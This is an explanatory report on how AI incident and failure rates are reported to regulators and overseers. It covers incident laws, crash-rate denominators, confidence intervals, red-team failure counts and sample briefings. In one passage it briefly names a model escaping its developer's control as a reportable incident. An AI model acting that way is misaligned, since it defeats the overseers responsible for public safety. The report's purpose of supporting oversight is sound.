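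Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Its safety chapter sets deadlines of two to 15 days for initial incident reports, depending on the harm. It also has developers estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, in either numbers or words. A range of percentages or the word "moderate" would be acceptable, and presumably so would Anthropic's "very low".

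### California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York opened a registration portal for its similar law, the RAISE Act, in November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The California and New York laws cover developers of the most capable models and focus on "critical safety incidents", such as a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. Developers have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York, according to a legal summary by Pozza, Scott and White.

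The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) sets out four required items for the state's incident reporting form: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The form doesn't have to include the number of users or requests. From 2028, a state office will send the governor and legislators an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information about these incidents. Legislators could learn that incidents rose from four to eight without learning how much use of the models had grown.

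Usage figures would help only a little with counts this small. If use stayed the same and the incidents were independent, chance alone would split 12 incidents at least as unevenly as four and eight about 39% of the time.

According to the bill text from the New York State Senate, reporting under the RAISE Act lets the government monitor whether dangerous capabilities are emerging. Measuring safety isn't the Act's main purpose. One report of a model escaping its developer's control would be important no matter how many requests the model had handled without trouble.

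### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats evidence collected before a device goes on sale very differently from evidence collected afterwards. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA recommended that makers report test performance with confidence intervals, including for relevant groups of patients. These tests have a known number of cases, so an official reviewing an application can judge how precise the results are. The FDA recommends this reporting rather than requiring it, but a company seeking approval has good reason to follow the guidance.

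Once a medical device is on the market, its manufacturer must report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions linked to it. Manufacturers don't have to include how often hospitals used the device, and the FDA warns that the reports alone can't be used to determine how common a problem is or to compare two devices. An official may therefore know a device's error rate and margin of error from a study of 1,000 patients, but have only individual incident reports for the next million patients.

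### Why incident counts can rise when a system gets safer

The number of incidents a regulator hears about is

reported incidents = uses × failure rate × share of failures reported

Suppose the invented assistant handles 50 million requests a week, fails seriously on 3 in 10,000, and people report 1% of those failures. The regulator receives 150 reports a week. A year later it receives 300. Any of the following could be the reason:

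| Explanation | Requests a week | Failures per 10,000 | Share reported | Reports a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More use | 100 million | 3 | 1% | 300 |
| A worse system | 50 million | 6 | 1% | 300 |
| Better reporting | 50 million | 3 | 2% | 300 |
| A safer system with far more use | 200 million | 1.5 | 1% | 300 |

In the last row, each request is half as likely to fail, but the assistant causes twice as many failures in total. A customer might reasonably welcome this change while an official responsible for public safety worries about it.

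Michael Santoro, a management professor at Santa Clara University, argues in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (2026) that nobody can interpret a count of harms without a count of the opportunities for harm. He calls this the most important unsolved measurement problem in AI governance. Public databases list thousands of AI incidents, but most kinds of AI have no matching record of use. In hiring, for example, an estimated 99% of Fortune 500 companies use applicant tracking systems. That figure doesn't show how many individual decisions AI influenced, and employers aren't required to report that number.

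By asking for the number of requests, the regulator could rule out the first and last rows of the table, but it still couldn't tell whether the system was worse or the reporting was better. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* also separates exposure, reporting and the rate of harm. It proposes estimating trends in harm and exposure from public sources, with a level of confidence that depends on the quality of the data.

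### Three denominators for medical AI

Santoro considers healthcare the hardest case, because AI can affect one patient's care at several points. He sets out three possible denominators. The narrowest is a single model output, such as a risk score, whether or not a clinician sees it. The next is a clinical decision in which the AI makes a recommendation and a clinician responds. The broadest is a patient encounter during which any AI system is active.

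Suppose a hospital links six injuries a year to its AI systems, which are used in 10,000 patient encounters. Each encounter involves three AI-assisted decisions and 200 outputs.

| Denominator | Opportunities | Injury rate |
|---|---|---|
| Model outputs | 2 million | 3 in a million |
| AI-assisted decisions | 30,000 | 2 in 10,000 |
| Patient encounters | 10,000 | 6 in 10,000 |

The highest rate is 200 times the lowest. A supplier could halve the rate per output by making the software recalculate each risk score twice as often, with no benefit to patients.

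Santoro thinks hospitals could count AI-assisted decisions if electronic records flagged them, which most currently don't. This count looks like the best of the three denominators for software that advises clinicians. It works less well when software fails to raise an alarm, because a missed alarm produces no recommendation to count. Patient encounters are a better denominator for those failures.

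None of these rates would show that the AI caused the injuries. Santoro points out that proving that would take a comparison with similar patients whose clinicians had no AI. Even counting the injuries is difficult, because hospitals have no standard way to detect when AI contributed to a safety event, according to Economou, a speaker quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting*. Economou was describing Duke Health's work, which includes managing more than 100 algorithms.

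Santoro also wants separate rates by race, gender, insurance status and type of care, since an average can hide harm to one group. These separate rates would be less precise than the overall rate. If 1,000 of the hospital's 10,000 encounters were with one group of patients, and none of those patients was injured, the 95% upper bound on that group's injury rate would be 0.3%. That is five times the hospital's overall rate of 0.06%, so the hospital couldn't claim that the group was at least as safe as its patients overall. Pooling data from many hospitals would help, if they all used the same denominator.

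### Crashes without miles

Santoro writes that automated vehicles are the one area of AI where the denominator problem "largely does not exist". The denominator is miles driven, and he says federal crash reporting, vehicle registrations and on-board data make both crashes and miles observable.

Since 2021, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. Companies record the miles their fleets drive, which are a natural measure of exposure, but the order doesn't require them to report mileage. NHTSA cautions that its crash totals aren't adjusted for exposure, so a company with 50 crashes may be safer than one with five if its fleet drove much farther.

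In May 2026, NHTSA began examining the automated driving company Avride after identifying 16 crashes, all with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. Avride replied that its incidents had steadily declined relative to mileage, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. At their 2013 rate, American drivers would have 16 reported crashes in about 8.4 million miles, so whether Avride's cars crashed more often than people do depends on how far they drove. Even this comparison would be rough, because companies must report some minor crashes that human drivers never report to the police.

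NHTSA noticed from descriptions of individual crashes that Avride's cars had changed lanes into other vehicles and failed to slow for stopped ones. In August it received Avride's recall of 223 vehicles, whose software could change lanes without yielding. The descriptions were enough to identify a dangerous pattern without a crash rate, which is a good argument for collecting them even without mileage data.

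Incident databases do much worse at tracking trends. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* divides the history of an AI harm into six phases, much as epidemiologists describe the course of an epidemic. For automated vehicles, the study compared phases inferred from the public AI Incident Database with those from California's mandatory reports. The two agreed hardly more often than chance would produce, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.062. Kappa is

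(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

so if the two sources would agree half the time by luck, a kappa of 0.062 means that they agreed about 53% of the time. Experts reading the same data did find boundaries between phases that the statistical method missed. For deepfakes, the study identified a change in March 2022 but had no independent record to check it against.

### Waymo's crash rates

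Researchers can calculate a crash rate for Waymo because the company chooses to publish its mileage. Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) did so in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, using the crashes Waymo had reported to NHTSA and the 56.7 million miles its cars had driven without anyone behind the wheel up to January 2025.

Waymo's cars had crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse 85% less often than human drivers (95% confidence interval: 39% to 99%). They had injury-causing collisions with other vehicles at intersections 96% less often (87% to 99%). An official can conclude from the first interval that Waymo's cars had fewer serious-injury crashes, but not whether the reduction was closer to 39% or 99%. Waymo's later total of 270 million miles gives much stronger evidence.

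The result also depends on which human drivers the cars are compared with. A national average would include rural roads and motorways, which were not part of the driverless service studied. Kusano and colleagues instead used crash records from the areas where Waymo operates and adjusted them for where in each city its cars drive. This comparison is fairer but requires more choices, which Waymo's own staff made.

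Unreported crashes require one of the most important choices. NHTSA estimates that drivers don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, while Waymo has to report its own. Correcting for this multiplies the human rate by

1 / (1 − 0.32) ≈ 1.47

Suppose a company reports an 82% reduction in injury crashes after making this correction. Without it, the reduction would be about 74%. The correction is reasonable, since human drivers would look safer than they are without it. But the eight-point difference comes from an estimate about human drivers, and an interval based only on crash counts would leave out any error in that estimate.

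An average human baseline includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. It suits a regulator who wants to know whether replacing typical drivers would prevent injuries. A regulator who wants automated cars to match a sober, attentive driver would need a lower baseline, and Waymo's advantage over it would be smaller.

Crash rates for automated road vehicles can be calculated only when a company publishes its miles driven or a state requires it to report them. NHTSA could largely fix this by adding monthly mileage to its existing crash-reporting order. The agency plans to consult on how to assess automated driving, including which metrics to use for tracking safety.

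### The case for and against mandatory rates

The best argument for requiring companies to report rates is that voluntary reporting is selective. Waymo's low crash rate gives it a commercial reason to publish its mileage, but a company with a high rate has a reason to withhold the same information. Santoro adds that several large insurers have asked regulators for permission to limit their cover for AI-related claims, and expects insurers to favour companies that can demonstrate safe outcomes. Pressure from insurers might then lead some companies to report rates without a law, but the insurers could keep the figures private.

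A required rate could still give false precision. If a law required the annual probability that a model will cause a catastrophe, the reported figure would be a guess, much like NASA management's figure for the shuttle. This concern is much weaker for failures that happen often enough to count, particularly if the law also requires the number of tests and a confidence interval, much as the STREAM standard does.

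Developers would also have a reason to choose tests they can pass. A police force can meet a limit on false alerts per person scanned even when most of its alerts are wrong, as happened in the Oxford Circus deployment. The developer of the invented assistant could halve its reported failure rate by attracting another 50 million trivial requests a week, on which the assistant never fails. A developer could also test version after version until one passed.

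Outside auditors could make this harder if they chose the test and the denominator themselves. A proposed successor to New York's law would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors, according to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

Cost is the objection that has most visibly affected legislation. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, citing a heavier compliance burden than it had expected and the risk of significantly higher costs. But it attributed these problems to late standards and missing national authorities, so the delay is weak evidence that measuring accuracy is itself too expensive.

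The cost depends mostly on how low a failure rate the regulator wants to rule out. If checking one answer costs $1, showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 failure-free answers, which cost $30,000 to check. For 1 in a million, the cost is $3 million. That could ruin a small company, but New York's law covers only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, for which it is at most 0.6% of revenue.

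Requiring developers to report the number of uses with each incident should add little work, since developers of online models already count requests for billing and capacity planning. They might object that usage figures are trade secrets, but that objection is weak in New York, where the incident reports are already exempt from the state's freedom-of-information law.

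## How can a rare-failure rate be reported so that it can be acted on?

A developer doesn't have to wait for a law before reporting a failure rate with its denominator and margin of error. For the invented assistant, what an overseer needs for a release decision fits on half a page. Suppose the company's current assistant failed seriously on 48 of 40,000 requests in an earlier test, and the company allows at most 5 serious failures in 10,000 requests. The briefing might read:

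> The new assistant almost certainly fails less often than the current one, but we haven't yet shown that it meets our safety limit of 5 serious failures in 10,000 requests. A serious failure is an answer or action that could injure someone, expose private data or cost a customer more than $1,000. The new assistant failed seriously on 3 of 10,000 requests drawn at random from last month's English-language traffic, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.6 to 8.8 in 10,000. At 50 million requests a week, we expect about 15,000 serious failures a week (interval 3,100 to 43,800), compared with a limit of 25,000. The current assistant fails on 12 in 10,000 requests (48 of 40,000), or about 60,000 a week. We did not test other languages, conversations of more than 20 messages or deliberate attacks, so the interval does not cover them. If the new assistant's true rate is 3 in 10,000, a test of 100,000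 requests would have nearly a 90% chance of showing that it meets the limit.

### What supports each element

| Element | Support |
|---|---|
| Definition of a serious failure | Sensible practice |
| Failures and tests as counts | Arithmetic, and an experiment on online workers |
| Fixed denominator of 10,000 | Experiments on patients and other lay people |
| Confidence interval | Arithmetic, and experiments on the public that found little loss of trust |
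| Weekly failures at both ends of the interval | Arithmetic, and an experiment in which a calculator helped US officials |
| Comparison with the current assistant | Experiments, including one on US officials |
| What the company did not test | Sensible practice |
| Safety limit | Sensible practice |

None of these experiments tested the elements together, or on people deciding about an AI system.

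The definition of a failure comes early in the report because every later figure depends on it. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) gave two small language models the same 90 risky prompts, 100 times each, and counted failures in three ways.

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N, per 100,000 answers | GPT-OSS 20B, per 100,000 answers | Ratio |
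|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5,361 | 1,262 | 4.2 |
| Also failures to refuse | 19,504 | 1,715 | 11.4 |
| Also gibberish | 19,504 | 7,821 | 2.5 |

In a conventional test with three answers per prompt, the two models had scored 97.8% and 98.9%. An overseer could therefore hear that Gemma was about as safe as GPT-OSS, 2.5 times worse or 11 times worse. (Because the prompts were risky ones, none of these rates would apply to ordinary traffic.)

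Counts also need a stated unit. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, cites Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model, in which 4 of 328 prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but didn't report how many of those were harmful. The number could be anywhere from 4 to 20, so the rate of harmful responses, which is the rate users face, is unknown. In a preliminary review of nine such reports from leading developers, Kaur found only one result with both an exact number of failures and an exact number of tests.

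Raw counts show how much testing there was, but 3 and 48 failures are hard to compare without converting both to rates per 10,000. The new assistant's measured rate is 75% lower than the current one's, though the true reduction could be anywhere from 22% to 95%.

People tend to notice an interval without taking in how wide it is. Converting both ends into weekly failures shows that they differ by about 40,000 failures a week. This may make the width harder to overlook, though the experiments on intervals didn't test this.

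An overseer can see where the interval stops applying from a list of what the company didn't test. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, recommends also reporting where the dangerous failures occurred. Suppose all three of the assistant's failures were on questions about medicines, which made up 2% of the test. The company could have its staff answer those questions instead. The other 9,800 requests had no failures, which gives an upper bound of about 3 in 10,000, within the limit. But the company would have chosen which requests to exclude after seeing the failures, so it should run a fresh test before relying on that bound.

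The company should set the limit before the test, as Kaur recommends for all decision criteria. Otherwise it can pick a limit that the result already meets.

### If the test found no failures

Suppose the new assistant had completed all 10,000 requests without a serious failure. The middle of the briefing would change to:

> The new assistant had no serious failures in 10,000 test requests. The 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 3 in 10,000, which would mean 15,000 failures a week. The current assistant has about 12 failures on the same test.

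The first sentence gives a count because a failure rate above zero can be rounded to "0%". *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that 0% without a denominator or a rounding rule doesn't establish that the count was zero. Four failures in 1,000 requests is 0.4%, which rounds to 0%, but at the assistant's volume that rate would mean 200,000 failures a week.

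The last sentence reports what Kaur calls a positive control, a run of the same test on a model known to have the fault. If the test missed the fault in that model, finding nothing in the new assistant would mean little. According to Kaur, developers routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often the test detects the fault in them.

The new assistant now meets the limit of 5 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. Whether 95% is enough depends on the cost of being wrong, and Kaur gives a rule for working this out. The rule compares two possible rates, for example the limit itself and half of it. A clean test is less likely at the higher rate, by a factor of

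(1 − 0.0005)^10,000 / (1 − 0.00025)^10,000 ≈ 0.08

An overseer who started with even odds between the two rates would therefore end with odds of about 1 to 12 on the higher one. The overseer should release the assistant only if those odds are no higher than 1 to L, where

L = cost of releasing an unsafe system / cost of an unnecessary delay

If an unsafe release would be 100 times as bad as a delay, the odds have to fall to 1 to 100, which takes about 18,400 requests without a failure. So the same test without failures could be enough for a company but far too short for a regulator. The rule makes that disagreement explicit, but the result also depends on the starting odds and the two rates chosen for comparison, none of which come from the test.

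### If the rate was modelled

Readers can easily mistake a modelled rate for a count of observed failures. In the earlier importance-sampling example, the developer ran 10,000 requests, half of them on one risky topic, and calculated a failure rate of 2 in a million. A reader might think the developer ran a million tests and saw two failures.

In *Communicating probability with natural frequencies and the equivalent binomial count*, Ferson (2019) proposes expressing both a calculated risk and its precision as "k out of n". The analyst chooses k and n so that an ordinary test with k failures in n trials would leave about the same uncertainty as the calculation. The ratio gives the size of the risk, and a small n indicates that there is little evidence. In Ferson's example, engineers calculate a tank's chance of an accident from the records of six parts, including 3 failures in 500 for one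 relay and none in 2,000 for the tank itself.

Ferson matches whole distributions, but a rougher conversion needs only the estimated rate and its standard error. It uses the formula for the variance of a beta distribution, a common way to describe an uncertain probability, which appears in *Research Note on Uncertain Probabilities and Abstract Argumentation* (2022). Rearranged for rare failures, the formula gives

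n ≈ rate / (standard error)²

k = rate × n

The developer estimated a failure rate of 2 in a million, with a standard error of about 0.2 in a million. That is as precise as an estimate based on about 100 failures in about 50 million trials.

Ferson tested whether people understand such counts by showing more than 300 online workers pairs of identical sunglasses with different customer ratings. The workers preferred a pair rated excellent by 66 of 198 customers to one rated excellent by 2 of 6, which suggests they took the larger sample as a sign of reliability. They also preferred "50 out of 100" to "50%", but "50%" to "2 out of 4". The slides don't give the share of workers who made each choice, and the ratings were common and desirable, unlike AI failures. A larger count of failures might alarm readers who neglect the denominator instead of reassuring them.

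For AI, the greater risk is that an overseer takes "100 out of 50 million" literally. The developer ran only 10,000 requests, and an equivalent count, like a confidence interval, gives no warning of the long conversations that the developer overlooked. A safer version of the briefing would be:

> We calculate that about 2 in a million requests fail seriously, or 100 a week. This estimate comes from 10,000 requests, half of them on one risky topic, and is right only if we have found every kind of request that fails. Counting alone gives an upper bound of 6 in 10,000, or 30,000 a week.

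The last figure comes from the 5,000 ordinary requests in the test, none of which failed. It is 300 times the modelled figure, and an overseer should see both.

A report should label an expert's guess as a guess. *Public presentations by Scott Ferson* suggests reading an expert's "1 in 1,000" as a range of at least 0.5 to 1.5 in 1,000. The equivalent minimum range for NASA management's estimate of 1 in 100,000 would have been far too narrow.

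### Nines of safety

The mathematician Terence Tao proposed a different unit in *Nines of safety* (2021). A 90% chance of avoiding a bad outcome is one nine of safety, 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. In general,

nines of safety = −log₁₀(failure rate)

The new assistant has 3.5 nines per request, the current one has 2.9, and the company's limit is 3.3.

Tao argues that percentages are a poor scale because the same one-point gap can represent very different changes in risk. A 98% success rate means twice as many failures as a 99% rate, a difference of 0.3 nines, while 50% and 51% differ by only 0.01 nines. With nines, successive reductions in failure also add instead of multiplying. If a filter independently stopped 90% of the assistant's serious failures, it would add one nine, bringing the assistant to 4.5 nines.

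Over m independent uses, a system loses roughly log₁₀(m) nines of reliability. Starting from 3.5 nines, an office that sends 1,000 requests loses about three and has roughly half a nine left. For the whole service's 50 million weekly requests, the same calculation gives −4.2. Tao reads a negative result as meaning that failure is very likely. Dropping the minus sign and raising 10 to that power gives the expected number of failures, about 15,000. A figure of "3.5 nines" therefore needs a denominator, just as a percentage does.

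The subtraction is also wrong when failures cluster. Tao imagines a workforce in which 10% of people always fail at a task and the rest always do it correctly. A randomly chosen worker then provides one nine of safety, whether they do the task once or a thousand times.

Tao's post doesn't test nines on readers. People judge 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million much alike when they see only one of them, and nines might help an overseer tell them apart. But nines could also make large differences look small. Going from 2.9 to 3.5 nines prevents about 45,000 serious failures a week, which an overseer might not guess from a gain of 0.6. A single figure in nines also leaves out the margin of error. The assistant's interval runs from 3.1 to 4.2 nines, so the test hasn't shown that the assistant reaches the 3.3 it needs. Nines are convenient for engineers who combine several safeguards, but a board would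 probably do better with the weekly counts.

### Evaluation Cards

The briefing covers one test by one developer. An overseer choosing among published models has to compare results from many sources. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website built for this purpose. By June 2026, the site held more than 100,000 results for 5,816 models. Each card shows a warning if a result lacks the settings needed to repeat the test, if the benchmark is poorly documented, if only the developer has reported a score, or if reported scores disagree.

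The default view is a summary for regulators and other non-technical readers, and researchers can switch to a more detailed one. Where the research view lists a missing setting by name, the summary reads, "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." The summary also explains what each benchmark measures, its intended use and its main caveat.

Reuel and colleagues based the design partly on interviews with 12 people, according to their participant list, though their discussion of limitations mentions ten. Five worked in policy, including an assistant to an EU politician and staff of government agencies that test models. All five said that policymakers need clear takeaways because they have little time for technical details, and one called the time that the cards save "huge". But the researchers recruited interviewees through their own networks and have not yet systematically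 tested whether the summary helps readers understand a result better.

The cards would be of limited help with rare failures. They flag a disagreement between two scores only if it exceeds 5%, regardless of how many tests each score is based on. Success rates of 99.97% and 99.7% would pass without a warning, although the second means ten times as many failures. Two small tests of the same model could differ enough by chance to trigger a warning. The cards also don't show whether a score is good enough for a particular use, so the overseer still has to set the limit. Reuel and colleagues warn that developers may wrongly present complete documentation as evidence of a good test.

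### Alarming totals and unread briefings

One objection to the briefing is that "15,000 serious failures a week" will frighten people into rejecting a system that is safer than what they have. This worry is reasonable, because there is evidence that counts bring individual victims to mind. It is less clear how much a weekly total adds to the fear. *Frequency or total number*, a study of how people perceive COVID-19 risk, notes that researchers know less about equivalent ways of writing frequencies than about the difference between frequencies and proportions.

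Without the total, the overseer would lack the figure that matters most for a release. The total should instead be kept and the benefits and alternatives given at the same scale, as the briefing does for the current assistant, with its 60,000 failures a week. The comparison is different if the alternative is to have no assistant. Suppose the company's staff could answer 5 million of the 50 million weekly requests, would fail seriously on 10 in 10,000 of them, and would leave the other 45 million unanswered. There would be 5,000 serious failures a week, a third as many as with the new assistant, but each answered request would be over three times as likely to go seriously wrong. An overseer would favour the assistant if shown only the rates, but the staff if shown only the totals. The decision depends on what answering the other 45 million requests is worth, and the company should support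 any claim about that with counts and a margin of error too.

In practice, a busy overseer may not read even half a page. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, argue that policymakers, clinicians and parents are unlikely to consult leaderboards or technical papers when deciding whether to adopt a system. They propose short summaries modelled on food nutrition labels, with links to the underlying tests.

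Even readers who finish a briefing may not follow the numbers. In a study of 342 students, *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning* (Chapman and Liu, 2009) found that natural frequencies mainly helped those who were already good with numbers, so the briefing opens with its conclusion in words. The briefing also needs numbers. In an experiment with 1,202 people, *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) found that readers' understanding of probabilities was closer to what was intended when they saw numbers, with or without words, than when they saw only words.

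A one-sentence summary could read, "We found 3 serious failures in 10,000 tests; the true rate could be as high as 8.8 in 10,000, and our limit is 5 in 10,000." Technical details, such as most of the 22 fields in Kaur's reporting template, can go in an appendix for the overseer's experts.

A company can easily check its draft by giving it to a few managers who know nothing about the test. They should be able to say how many serious failures the company expects each week, how many there could be, and whether the assistant has met the limit.
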